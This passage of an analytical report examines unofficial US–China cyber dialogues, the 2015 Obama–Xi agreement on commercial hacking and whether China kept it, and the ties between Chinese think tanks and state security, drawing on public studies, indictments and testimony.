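They also proposed judging each country by whether it kept to its own stated policy. This standard is fair in principle, but it would work only if the two countries agreed on attribution, and they did not.

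### The institute's closure and its Chinese contacts

The EastWest Institute closed on 31 January 2021. After reviewing its options for four months, the board blamed the pandemic and the financial difficulties that many non-profits faced. Bruce McConnell, the institute's president, said the pandemic had moved attention and money from international concerns to local ones. Nobody mentions US–China tensions as a cause in the full statement, which the Atlantic Council (2021) published.

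The institute divided its programmes among other organisations. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, took the dialogue between retired US and Chinese military officers and officials, which the statement calls "military-to-military". The George H. W. Bush Foundation for U.S.-China Relations took a dialogue between political party leaders. Observer Research Foundation America took the cyber programme, which the statement describes as work with developing countries on cyberweapons and research on the security of technology supply chains. The statement names no successor for the talks with the Internet Society of China, which may have lapsed years earlier, since there is no known joint report after 2013.

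The EastWest Institute had other Chinese contacts who discussed cyber issues, including some in the armed forces. A centre at China's National University of Defense Technology translated the 2012 paper, according to the institute's *Cyber Detente Between the United States and China* web page. The institute's *Strategic Trust-Building* describes a dialogue in Chengdu that had cybersecurity on its agenda and included meetings with two senior PLA generals. The transfer to Stimson meant that contacts of this kind could continue there. The internet engineers had no such arrangement, although they were free to stay in touch on their own.

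### The Belfer Center's crisis scenario

In April 2019, Harvard's Belfer Center hosted its second working group meeting with the China Institute for International Strategic Studies (CIISS), a Beijing think tank with military ties. The 20 participants were former government and military officials, academics and people from business and technology companies. General Hao Yeli was one of the Chinese participants, according to the Belfer Center's *U.S.-China Cybersecurity Group Explores Mutual Interests, Goals*.

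The group worked through an imaginary cyberattack by a third party on critical infrastructure, and both sides discussed what their governments and companies would do. This premise was easier than the one in the second CSIS–CICIR exercise, because nobody had to imagine that their own government was guilty. The danger was still real, because a criminal group or another country could cause damage that Washington and Beijing blamed on each other. But the exercise was less useful for learning how either government would behave if the other had attacked it.

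Participants also discussed AI, intellectual property theft, Huawei, arms control and the sale and spread of malware on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. In *Belfer Center Convenes U.S.-China Cyber Security Working Group*, Voo, the project's research director, announced further meetings for Shanghai in August and Cambridge in November. Voo was to lead the design of a joint framework for stability in cyberspace, with malware as a possible area for cooperation. Malware resembled spam, the EastWest Institute's choice, in that both countries suffer from it and can discuss it without admitting wrongdoing.

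Harvard paid for the dialogue through its Global Institute and the president's office. The Belfer Center's announcements list the topics but not what either side said it would do after an attack, so outsiders can't judge whether the exercise revealed anything new.

### The digital-economy dialogue

The National Committee's digital-economy dialogue began in Washington in March 2019 with ten participants from each country. They discussed data governance, supply-chain risks and internet-connected devices. Later rounds added semiconductors, business software and AI, so it is a cyber dialogue only in a broad sense. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, leads the American side.

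The Chinese host has changed more than once. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the original partner was the Guanchao Cyber Forum, part of a Chinese internet security conference. Two more Chinese organisations joined it as hosts in 2020, and one of them, the China Institute for Innovation & Development Strategy, hosted alone in 2021. The China-U.S. Green Fund took over in 2022. Its chairman, Xu Lin, used to work at China's economic planning agency. The committee doesn't explain the changes, but the dialogue still met every year and produced written recommendations.

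The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records the results of the eighth round, held in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. The Americans recognised that Chinese controls on rare earths were hurting the US semiconductor and defence industries, and the Chinese acknowledged that those controls could cost China market share. The two groups also recognised that they used the word "safety" differently. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, so two delegations can agree to discuss "AI safety" and mean different things by it.

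On AI, they recommended that the two governments:

- agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure
- open talks on AI safety and security, concentrating on tests whose results both countries could use
- establish a high-level dialogue among leading laboratories and safety experts on scenarios in which people lose control of AI, and protect it from swings in the wider relationship

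The ban on attacks is the most ambitious of these. It depends on attribution, as did the similar proposal that RAND's analysts tested on Chinese experts in 2015. The participants did not explain how either government would detect a violation.

They also recommended easier visas for Chinese scholars attending conferences, common standards for next-generation (6G) mobile networks, and a joint technical group to clarify export licensing. Some proposals were commercial, such as using Chinese batteries to power American data centres. With so many requests in one document, an official could easily accept the convenient ones and ignore the rest.

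The participants described Track II talks as "often serving as the only functioning venue" for substantive exchange on issues that official talks neglected, though they had an obvious interest in thinking so. On the last day of the group's meeting, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to delay several of the trade measures the group had been discussing. The governments opened official AI talks in September 2026, 11 months after the group had asked for them, but that doesn't show that anyone acted on its advice.

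### How the three designs compare

| | EastWest Institute–Internet Society of China | Belfer Center–CIISS | National Committee digital-economy dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main topic | Spam, then hacking | Preventing cyber conflict | Chips, AI, data and mobile networks |
| Participants | Mostly network engineers and other technical experts | Former officials and officers, academics, businesspeople | Former officials, academics, industry representatives |
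| Public output | Spam report with 46 practices; summary of ten hacking recommendations | Announcements and a plan for a joint framework | A consensus document after each round |
| Who would have to act | Mostly companies | Governments and companies | Mostly governments |

The spam talks could most easily have produced a practical result, because some of the experts worked for the companies that would have to make the changes, and a company can block a network port without an agreement between governments. The lack of any recorded adoption is therefore more disappointing than it would be for a proposal that needed presidential approval.

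Participants in the digital-economy dialogue can write recommendations about export controls and cyberattacks, but only governments can carry them out. The dialogue's 2025 delegation lists include nobody from a leading AI developer, although the participants wanted such companies in future talks. The delegations had 16 Chinese members and eight Americans, though the National Committee describes the dialogue as evenly divided.

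The Belfer Center's group had the closest known military links of the three and published the least, so the value of its meetings depends mostly on whom the participants briefed afterwards. One participant seems to have brought experience from the meetings to a later delegation. A Hao Yeli, apparently the general at Harvard, was in the Chinese digital-economy delegation in 2025, listed as an adviser to an electronics trade association.

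## Did unofficial talks lead to the 2015 cyber agreement?

Unofficial talks probably did not lead directly to the agreement. In September 2015 Xi Jinping promised that China would not hack foreign companies to help its own, a subject on which the talks had made almost no progress in six years. The most convincing explanation for his promise is that the United States threatened sanctions shortly before a summit that Xi wanted to go well. Unofficial talks may have helped with less contentious parts of the agreement, such as cooperation against cybercrime, but no public account traces any of its wording to them.

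### The Cyber Working Group and the 2014 indictments

Secretary of State John Kerry announced the official Cyber Working Group on 13 April 2013, during a visit to China, and the group first met in Washington on 8 July. Senior civilian and military officials from both countries discussed norms, espionage and intellectual property theft, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Meet on Cybersecurity* (2013). An American official called the talks constructive, and the two sides planned to meet again by the end of the year.

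Washington was also considering penalties. In December 2013, American officials gave the Chinese a non-paper, an unofficial note used to raise ideas without committing a government, that discussed indictments and sanctions if the hacking continued. James Lewis, who led the American side of the CSIS–CICIR talks, gave this account in *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement*, a 2015 CSIS commentary.

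On 19 May 2014, US prosecutors charged five officers of the PLA's Unit 61398 with 31 counts of hacking, economic espionage and related crimes. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists six victims: Westinghouse, SolarWorld's American subsidiaries, U.S. Steel, Allegheny Technologies, Alcoa and the steelworkers' union. It was the first time the United States had charged known state actors with hacking.

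The prosecutors connected the alleged thefts to particular deals and disputes. They alleged that one officer stole designs for pipes and pipe supports in 2010, while Westinghouse was building four nuclear power plants in China. Another allegedly took the union's strategy emails in 2012, around the time it was publicly criticising Chinese trade practices. A third had allegedly worked on a "secret" database about the iron and steel industries for a Chinese state-owned company. Without such connections, the officers would have looked like ordinary spies. No court has tested the allegations, because the officers never stood trial.

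China rejected the charges immediately. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), a spokesman said the Chinese government and military had never stolen trade secrets online, and accused the United States of large-scale cyber theft and surveillance. He announced that China was suspending the working group because of an American "lack of sincerity".

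Many commentators thought the indictments were a mistake. In *Cyber Détente is Possible*, Austin (2014) blamed them alone for the breakdown and pointed out that China had stayed in the working group even after Snowden's revelations about American spying. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expected the indictments to do more diplomatic harm than good in the near term.

For more than a year, events seemed to support the critics. Kerry's officials tried to revive the group in Beijing in July 2014 but came home "empty-handed", according to FCW's *No thawing of cyber tensions on Kerry's Beijing trip* (2014). The group was still suspended in May 2015, when Christopher Painter, the State Department's cyber coordinator, told the Senate that American officials had nevertheless "continued to engage Chinese cyber experts" (*Testimony of Christopher M. E. Painter*, 2015). He didn't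 say where. He could have been referring to the CSIS–CICIR round in Washington that February, but his description would also fit embassy meetings.

### The sanctions threat and the last-minute talks

On 1 April 2015, President Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the US assets of anyone responsible for serious cyberattacks, including the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Lewis links the order to North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures a few months earlier.

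Hackers then stole personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. The administration did not publicly accuse China, but Lewis writes that officials freely did so in private briefings. Sanctions were a middle option in the internal debate, and some officials wanted a much more forceful response. According to Lewis, a few Chinese officials said they feared retaliation.

At the end of August 2015, newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye. On 16 September, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop". *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), a briefing for Congress, mentions media reports that China had arrested a handful of hackers at Washington's request before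 Xi's visit.

Earlier in September Xi had sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's top security official, to Washington for talks on cyber issues. On 22 September Xi told an audience in Seattle that his government would not engage in commercial theft or encourage anyone else to. Lewis says there was still no deal two days before the presidents met. They announced one on 25 September.

### What the word "intent" does

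Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". This clause has the same wording in the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015).

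Because of the word "intent", China would violate the agreement if its hackers stole an aircraft maker's designs to help a Chinese competitor, but not if they stole the same designs to learn how to shoot the aircraft down. Lewis (2017), in *China's Information Controls, Global Media Influence, and Cyber Warfare Strategy*, told a congressional commission that the United States had carefully worded the agreement so that both countries could continue political and military espionage. The theft of the personnel records, which did much to bring about the sanctions threat, would therefore not have violated it.

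The wording also makes violations hard to prove, because an investigator has to show how the thieves intended to use the files. FireEye's analysts often see hackers target material that both an army and a manufacturer could use, such as navigation technology. They say such thefts are hard to classify without knowing who ends up using the data.

The word "knowingly" creates another difficulty. Lewis believed that local PLA units stole commercial secrets and sold them to Chinese companies for cash or favours. China's leaders could call this private crime and deny knowing about it. Obama partly accepted this kind of excuse in the White House's *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), agreeing that Xi couldn't guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. But he expected China to act once it learned of a theft, so the excuse would be weaker after Washington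 handed over evidence.

Xi left out the words about intent when he summarised the promise at the news conference. Taken literally, his version would have banned stealing intellectual property, including weapons designs, for any purpose. The Chinese ministry published the full clause, so he was probably abbreviating it.

The promise was still a significant change. Rollins and colleagues thought it appeared to be the first time China had accepted the American distinction between hacking for national security and hacking for profit. It was also easy for China to present at home. The foreign ministry had always denied that China stole trade secrets, so Xi could accept a rule against it without admitting that China had ever done so.

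### The ministerial dialogue, hotline and mailbox

The agreement created a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime that was supposed to meet twice a year. China's delegation would include the police, the MSS, the justice ministry and the internet regulator. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security would lead the American side. The ministers would review how quickly and how well each government answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Lewis says the FBI sent the Chinese police ministry 11 requests in 2013 and received two responses.

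The new dialogue did not include the PLA, which Lewis held responsible for most hacking against the United States. Military officials had attended the 2013 working group, but in 2015 China refused regular talks between the two armed forces on cybersecurity. Lewis thought these talks were the main thing the United States had asked for and not received.

The hotline was also for law enforcement. Officials could use it to escalate problems that arose while they were handling requests for help, but the agreement did not describe it as a line for military crises. In June 2016, nearly a year after the presidents announced the hotline, the two sides agreed on its scope and procedures at the second ministerial round and planned to test it before September, according to the Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016). A similar delay would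 matter for the AI incident channel agreed in September 2026.

By then, the two governments had also held a joint tabletop exercise in April 2016 and planned another. They also arranged a seminar on protecting networks and agreed to share malware samples regularly. Officials had begun discussing norms in a separate group of senior experts that the presidents had promised.

The shared mailbox was also slow to appear, and it is the only part with a published measure of use. According to the Council on Foreign Relations post, Chinese participants credited more than 2,000 incidents to it in January 2017, mainly involving botnets, counterfeit websites and website vulnerabilities. Like spam, these are problems for both countries, so even if the number is right, it does not show whether China had stopped stealing trade secrets.

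### Did China keep its promise?

FireEye made the most detailed early attempt to find out. Its analysts reviewed 72 groups that they suspected of operating from China or supporting the Chinese state, using data from early 2013 to mid-2016. They counted a compromise each time a group entered a victim's network remotely. They found 262, of which 182 were on American networks and 80 elsewhere.

Chinese hacking began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started the decline. By June 2016 the number of breaches had dropped by 90% in two years, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). FireEye's analysts attributed the decline to Xi's military and political reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and pressure from Washington. They also saw a drop in the run-up to Xi's visit, and suggested that someone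 might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity.

FireEye had an interest in crediting public exposure for the decline in hacking, because Mandiant, which exposed Unit 61398 in a 2013 report, had since become part of FireEye. But a company that sells protection against hackers gains little from reporting a decline, which makes that finding more believable.

The count is still an imperfect measure of compliance. It includes ordinary spying, which the agreement allows, and covers only networks that FireEye could observe through its customers and products. The count would also have fallen if Chinese hackers had become better at hiding. Laura Galante, FireEye's director of threat intelligence, told Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that hackers were still breaking into networks but that her team was seeing less data theft. She acknowledged that it was hard to tell whether the intruders worked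 for a state or had economic motives.

Some of the later intrusions looked suspicious. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Three of them entered the networks of four firms that made semiconductors or chemicals for producing them, although FireEye did not see them take any data. At an American technology company, hackers collected data about navigation software and appeared to be preparing to remove it. This data could have either a military or a commercial use.

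Some Chinese hackers may simply have changed targets. In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016), Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab described a wave of new spying on Russian government agencies and technology firms, and on targets in India, Japan and South Korea. One group seemed to have stopped attacking the American energy sector and turned to Russia and other former Soviet republics.

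In May 2017 Lewis testified that China "appears to be living up to its commitments" and that commercial espionage against American companies seemed to have decreased. He warned that the changes would probably also give China a more focused and effective intelligence service.

American officials were much more critical by the end of 2018. In November the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still supporting the theft of American companies' secrets. In December prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with hacking technology companies and firms that manage other companies' computer systems. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the alleged hacking violated the 2015 promise.

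The prosecutors said that Zhu and Zhang worked with the MSS's Tianjin bureau, whereas the men charged in 2014 were PLA officers. This fits the theory that the MSS took over commercial hacking as Xi reorganised the armed forces. But two criminal cases cannot establish a general shift. The campaign in the 2018 indictment also allegedly began in 2006, so hackers linked to the MSS may have been stealing commercial secrets all along.

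The agreement contains no penalties and no procedure for deciding whether a theft violated it, so critics call it unenforceable. In 2015 Lewis replied that this is normal for a strategic understanding between rivals. He expected some cheating and thought the two governments would establish the limits in practice, through how Washington responded to it. As of October 2015 the Treasury had not used the April sanctions order against anyone.

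Commercial hacking of American companies probably did fall for several years, and the 2015 agreement may have helped to keep it down. But the decline began before the agreement, and American officials were reporting violations about three years after it.

### Why did China agree?

The three main explanations are compatible with one another, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
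|---|---|
| American coercion | China concedes soon after a credible threat, on the subject of that threat |
| Interest in a successful summit | China concedes just before the leaders meet, even without a threat |
| Groundwork by unofficial talks | The agreement contains ideas from the talks, or Chinese participants change their position before their government does |

The timing fits well with the explanation that US coercion led to the agreement. China made its promise in September 2015, within weeks of the sanctions reports, and conceded the point over which the United States had threatened it. Lewis argues that the earlier indictments also had a "powerful effect" and that China did not want sanctions on top of them. In FireEye's data, hacking began to decline at about the time of the indictments, which gives his argument some support.

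A threat of this kind works only if the target believes it can be caught. Lewis says the United States deliberately revealed how much better it had become at identifying hackers when it blamed North Korea for the Sony attack. In 2017 he reported that PLA representatives privately accepted that the United States had this ability. That is hard to reconcile with Chinese participants still disputing attribution at the January 2017 CSIS–CICIR round, unless some of them were defending a public position they didn't fully believe.

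The indictments are harder to fit into this explanation than the sanctions threat. China responded by leaving the working group and made no public concession for 16 months. Lewis blames the administration for waiting too long before increasing the pressure. He may be right, but he favoured combining pressure with accommodation and so had a stake in showing that the approach had succeeded.

China had already made one late concession before a presidential meeting. In June 2013 it was the last country in a UN expert group to oppose a statement that international law applies in cyberspace. Lewis thinks it probably dropped its objection because Xi was about to meet Obama at Sunnylands, in California, and Chinese officials did not want him to have to explain why China was alone. In the summer of 2015 the two governments were preparing for another meeting, Xi's visit in September. Segal noted that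 both wanted it to go well and that they spoke in general terms about a code of conduct for cyberspace.

Obama and Xi met in June 2013 and November 2014 without reaching an agreement on commercial hacking, so a summit was not enough by itself. In 2015, Washington added a public threat of sanctions, which would have embarrassed Xi badly if they had been imposed around his state visit. The summit and the threat together explain the timing better than either does alone, because the 2015 summit gave China a deadline and the threat gave it a reason to offer something on hacking in particular.

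Around the time of the summit, two Chinese fighters flew dangerously close to an American spy plane. It would be odd for a government that wanted a smooth visit to order this, and Lewis could not tell whether Xi, the PLA or a local commander was responsible.

Xi also had domestic reasons to agree. By 2017 Lewis thought these mattered as much as American pressure, though in 2015 he had emphasised the pressure more. Xi was trying to stop corruption in the armed forces and bring intelligence collection under his control. A ban on commercial hacking would stop PLA units from earning money on the side. This helps explain why the hacking was already declining before the promise, and why Xi may have given up less by making it than Americans assumed.

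The evidence that unofficial talks contributed to the 2015 agreement is strongest for its practical provisions. The CSIS–CICIR participants had identified the lack of crisis contacts by 2012, and Chinese analysts had suggested cooperation against crime. The agreement included a hotline and a dialogue on crime. The EastWest Institute had recommended in 2012 that China join an international network of police contacts for urgent computer-crime cases. In June 2016 the ministers discussed what appears to be the same network.

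These similarities are suggestive, but police contacts and hotlines are standard ideas in diplomacy. Officials could easily have thought of them without help, especially since they had been discussing cyber cooperation in the working group and at the UN.

Austin's article contains the clearest claim that unofficial talks prepared the way for official ones. He lists work by CSIS, the University of California at San Diego and the EastWest Institute among the developments before the 2013 working group. He also lists official contacts, including years of discussions at the UN and in an Asia-Pacific economic forum. Austin worked for the EastWest Institute, one of the organizations he lists. He wrote the article 14 months before the 2015 agreement, so it is evidence at most that unofficial talks contributed to the working group.

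The promise on commercial espionage is the hardest part to credit to unofficial talks, because the Chinese participants in the CSIS–CICIR series had refused to discuss whether such spying was legitimate. The more receptive experts RAND interviewed in May 2015 may have learned the American distinction between commercial and national security spying from years of unofficial talks, but the US government had also been explaining it through official channels.

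Lewis ran the best-known series of unofficial talks, so he had good reason to credit them. But he didn't mention them in his 2015 account of how the agreement came about. In 2017 he attributed the agreement to senior-level engagement, realistic proposals, the threat of penalties, and Xi's own agenda. This is strong evidence that the talks were not decisive, although he may have left out things he had learned in confidence.

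The talks could still have informed the American strategy. In July 2013 Lewis told a congressional hearing that in private the Chinese were no longer denying cyber theft. He did not say where he had heard this, but a CSIS–CICIR round had taken place two months earlier. Such information might have encouraged American officials to think pressure would work.

The agreement also gave people in the unofficial talks something to build on. In *Reducing and Managing U.S.-China Conflict in Cyberspace*, Segal describes a later paper he wrote with Tang Lan of CICIR on how the two countries could prevent cyber disputes from escalating. A stronger claim that the talks influenced the 2015 agreement would need records from the September negotiations showing, for example, that a negotiator had used a proposal from one of the dialogues.

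## Whom do the Chinese participants answer to?

Most Chinese participants in these dialogues work for institutes supervised by a ministry, a Communist Party body or the armed forces. CICIR's tie to the MSS is well documented, and scholars have linked CIISS to military intelligence. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), which hosts a current biosecurity dialogue, seems to belong to the foreign-affairs system, but the evidence is more circumstantial. These ties help American views reach Chinese officials. They also give intelligence officers a chance to collect information and look for recruits, although no public evidence shows that any of the cyber dialogues was itself an intelligence operation.

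### How China supervises its think tanks

China has more than 1,900 active think tanks. Grünberg and Stec (2024), in *Whispering Advice, Roaring Praises*, a study for the German research institute MERICS, sort them by how close they are to the state:

- **Official** think tanks are units of the party or the government, and party secretaries lead them.
- **Semi-official** think tanks belong to a university or another public body, which can veto their activities.
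- **Civil** think tanks are private, but since 2017 a government unit or a social science federation has had to review their political work, staffing, seminars and foreign exchanges.

A civil think tank that loses its supervisor can lose its legal registration. In 2019 the authorities forced the closure of the Unirule Institute of Economics, a respected centre that five professors had founded to promote market reform.

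This kind of supervision predates Xi's government. Shambaugh's 2002 survey, *China's International Relations Think Tanks*, draws on almost 20 years of visits. It found that every institute needed a sponsoring organ and that none was truly independent, though many claimed to be. Institutes sent their work to their sponsors and shared little with one another. An American host who chooses a partner institute is therefore also choosing which part of the Chinese government will hear the most about the meeting.

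Xi has demanded more loyalty from think tanks. In January 2015 the party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, instructed them to follow the party's lead and serve its needs, though the same document encouraged "bold exploration". Grünberg and Stec say that what think tanks tell foreigners must match official talking points, even in Track 1.5 and Track II meetings. They concede that the quality of closed-door talks is hard to measure, and their evidence that conversations have become more scripted is partly anecdotal.

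### The evidence on CICIR

The Open Source Center's *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011) is the best collection of evidence that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) answers to the Ministry of State Security (MSS). The centre was a US intelligence unit that monitored foreign media. Its analysts used only published material and did not coordinate the profile with other agencies, so the profile isn't confirmation from secret intelligence. Their strongest evidence is a 2009 description of CICIR as "subordinate" to the MSS in *Liaowang*, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, which had no obvious reason to invent that.

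Geng Huichang's career also supports the link. He was president of CICIR in the early 1990s and later became vice-minister and then, in 2007, minister of state security (Mattis 2011, *Assessing the Foreign Policy Influence of the Ministry of State Security*). The Open Source Center found no other senior MSS official who had worked at CICIR. Shambaugh had written that CICIR's leaders all had "lengthy and shadowy careers in the intelligence service", but gave no details.

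According to Shambaugh, the government put CICIR under the new MSS in the early 1980s, then moved it back under the party's Central Committee in 1999. When he wrote, the MSS still provided most of its funding, but its main customer was the group of senior leaders who coordinated foreign policy, so CICIR answered to both.

The weakest evidence comes from Hong Kong magazines. *Cheng Ming* claimed that CICIR was the MSS's "Eighth Bureau", and a rival magazine, *Chien Shao*, disputed this. The Open Source Center warned that *Cheng Ming* tended to sensationalise, but The Washington Times (2011) repeated the label in its story about the profile.

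CICIR's American partners knew about its connection to the MSS. On its translation website, CSIS describes CICIR as a top think tank under the MSS. According to a profile on the Federation of American Scientists' website, CICIR's analysts "do not hide" their affiliation, although they prefer to talk about their research from open sources. US ambassadors also visited CICIR, so meeting its staff was a normal part of diplomacy.

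### The evidence on CIISS and CACDA

The directory On Think Tanks describes CIISS as a "non-governmental academic group", but Shambaugh called it entirely a military organ. He linked it to the Second Department of the PLA's General Staff, which handled intelligence. *Chinese Military-Related Think Tanks and Research Institutions* (2002), by Bates Gill and James Mulvenon, found that the PLA's institutes carried out intelligence work and exchanges with foreigners as well as research. In 2013 Sun Jianguo, a serving deputy chief of the General Staff, became CIISS's chairman. The scholarly evidence is good, but the most direct evidence predates the reorganisation of the PLA's headquarters under Xi.

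A military title doesn't always indicate a military career. Menegazzi (2015), in *Chinese Military Think Tanks*, points out that many of the PLA experts foreigners meet are academics with a rank, and some have never served on active duty. Hao Yeli, the major general who took part in the Harvard talks, seems to have been closer to the command structure. According to her biography at CIIDS, the institute that hosted the digital-economy dialogue in 2021, she was deputy head of a General Staff department, which the biography doesn't name.

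CACDA, whose American partner in the biosecurity talks is the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), presents itself as a non-governmental association. Retired diplomats have led it, including Zhang Yan, who once headed the foreign ministry's arms control department. His career points to contacts in the ministry but does not establish who gives CACDA instructions. A public body presumably supervises CACDA, as with other Chinese associations, and the foreign ministry is the most likely candidate.

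| Host | Probable tie | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIR | MSS and the party's foreign-policy leadership | Official Chinese magazine, a former president's career, scholarly study | Strong |
| CIISS | Military intelligence | Scholarly studies, a serving officer as chairman | Fairly strong, but partly dated |
| CACDA | Foreign ministry | Careers of its leaders | Circumstantial |

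### How such ties can help

Shambaugh once gave a talk at a research centre belonging to Xinhua. When he visited another institute the next day, one with ties to the PLA and the MSS, its staff already had a typed record of the lecture, stamped "internal reference, carefully protect". This would alarm a speaker who had expected privacy, but it is useful to an American who wants Chinese officials to hear an argument, because the record spread quickly and reached a different bureaucracy.

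Leaders can also respond to the reports that think tanks submit. They write comments on them, known as *pishi*, and can use these to ask for more research. CICIR prepares background papers before leaders travel or receive visitors, so its analysts may brief a leader on people the analysts have just met. Mattis argues in *Beyond Spy vs. Spy* that scholars too often overlook the role of intelligence services in how a government processes information. On this view, a dialogue is worth holding because participants such as CICIR's analysts report on it to their government.

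Shambaugh found that Chinese think-tank staff sometimes carried messages that officials could not deliver through formal channels, and that the government used Track II meetings to test foreigners' reactions to ideas. Americans can learn something from these ideas if they recognise that the government is testing them.

A participant with official ties should also have a better idea of what Beijing permits. An independent scholar has to guess where the limits are and may stay well inside them to be safe, while someone whose institute helped prepare the policy can explain which parts are still under discussion. But well-connected people aren't necessarily candid, so a host may have to choose between access and openness. Shambaugh had more open conversations at the Shanghai Institute of International Studies than in Beijing, where experts "frequently parrot the Party line".

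Reaching the MSS also does not guarantee reaching the people who decide. In 2011 Mattis judged that the ministry had little political power of its own. Its minister, Geng, ranked below Meng Jianzhu, then the police minister, who later negotiated in Washington before the 2015 cyber agreement. Shambaugh thought CICIR's influence had been falling since the mid-1990s while that of the foreign ministry's institute rose. The MSS has since become more prominent. A more recent article in the China Leadership Monitor describes Xi's efforts to make it a powerful organisation and notes that officials with state security backgrounds now hold senior posts. A message passed through CICIR may therefore be more likely to reach decision-makers today than when the cyber talks began.

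### China Reform Forum

The same access can serve intelligence work. Shambaugh writes that the government allowed CICIR to meet foreigners from 1980 to make collecting intelligence easier. At a policy dialogue, intelligence work probably means learning what Americans think, who disagrees with whom and who is likely to enter government, rather than stealing documents.

The most detailed account of a think tank used as a cover for influence is about China Reform Forum, a Beijing institute that seemed close to China's leaders and sympathetic to reform. Alex Joske, a former analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, investigated it using open Chinese sources. He told Kuo (2023), in the interview *Spies and Lies*, that the MSS's Social Investigation Bureau had run the forum since its founding. Undercover officers worked there as scholars and managers. In *How China’s state security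 controls its narrative in the West*, Joske told Lee that one of them, Ding Huisong, was a career MSS officer whom many foreigners knew as a liberal-minded vice-president of the forum.

According to Joske, these officers helped foreign visitors meet Chinese leaders and often assured them that China would inevitably become democratic. The forum also promoted the theory of China's "peaceful rise", which held that the country could grow powerful without threatening others. The US embassy quoted the officers in dozens of cables. Joske says that some of them also ran agents in the United States and tried to blackmail or corrupt some of the scholars they met. He thinks the operation helped shape US policy, including Washington's call in the 2000s for China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international order.

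Ku (2023), in *How China’s Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled*, accepts the evidence that the MSS penetrated exchanges with American elites but doubts that this changed US policy. He notes that "peaceful rise" fitted much of China's behaviour at the time. Beijing was not yet pressing its claims in the South China Sea, and Washington, which was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, had its own reasons for wanting good relations. Ku's argument is persuasive, and the same objection applies to the claim that unofficial talks produced the 2015 cyber agreement.

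China Reform Forum hid its connection to the MSS, while an American who met with CICIR could know about its tie to the ministry and allow for it. However, The Washington Times found that not all of the more than 100 leaked US embassy cables mentioning CICIR identified it as an MSS affiliate. A reader in Washington could have mistaken the views of an intelligence ministry's analysts for those of ordinary academics.

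### The Mallory case

Kevin Mallory was a former CIA officer who spoke fluent Mandarin. By early 2017 his consulting business was failing and, according to prosecutors, he was in danger of losing his house. In February a recruiter who claimed to represent the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences contacted him on LinkedIn, NDTV reported. Mallory travelled to Shanghai in March and April to meet a man who called himself Michael Yang and said he worked for a think tank. Mallory concluded that Yang was an intelligence officer but continued dealing with him.

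Yang gave Mallory a phone for covert messages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage* reports that FBI analysts found he had completed the steps for sending at least five classified documents from it, and that at least two had gone through. One of the five contained details that could identify people who had helped the United States. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) put his payment at $25,000 and quoted a message he sent his contact, "Your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid."

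Mallory claimed he had been trying to expose Chinese spying methods, but a jury convicted him in June 2018. The judge then threw out two counts, delivering secrets and trying to deliver them, because prosecutors had not shown that those charges belonged in that court. The conspiracy conviction stood, and he received a 20-year sentence in May 2019.

The Shanghai academy is good cover because it is a real institution, one Shambaugh described as much more scholarly than policy-oriented. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Virginia Man Arrested and Charged With Espionage* gives the FBI's assessment that Chinese intelligence officers had claimed affiliation with the academy since at least 2014. NDTV reported that prosecutors believed the academy was a front for spying. The FBI's narrower claim is easier to reconcile with Shambaugh's description, because officers can claim affiliation without most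 of the academy's researchers being involved.

The two cases show that Chinese intelligence officers have posed as think-tank staff and that some tried to recruit the foreigners they met. A dialogue that brings together former officials could give such officers similar opportunities. Neither case shows that any particular dialogue was an intelligence operation. Mallory's recruiter found him on a networking site, and China Reform Forum did not host any of the cyber series.

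### The American participants

Chinese security officials could have similar suspicions about the Americans. Ash Carter, who directed the Belfer Center when it hosted CIISS in 2019, had been secretary of defense until 2017. Dennis Blair, who leads the American side of the digital-economy dialogue, once oversaw all the US intelligence agencies. Michael Sulmeyer, who attended the January 2017 cyber round, has served as assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, according to the biography in his article with Chang.

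Such moves between government and research are common in the United States, but Menegazzi found that few Chinese officials leave for a think tank in mid-career and later return. A Chinese participant could reasonably assume that some of the Americans would brief their government and might soon work for it again. The embassy cables show that American diplomats also sent home reports of what Chinese scholars told them.

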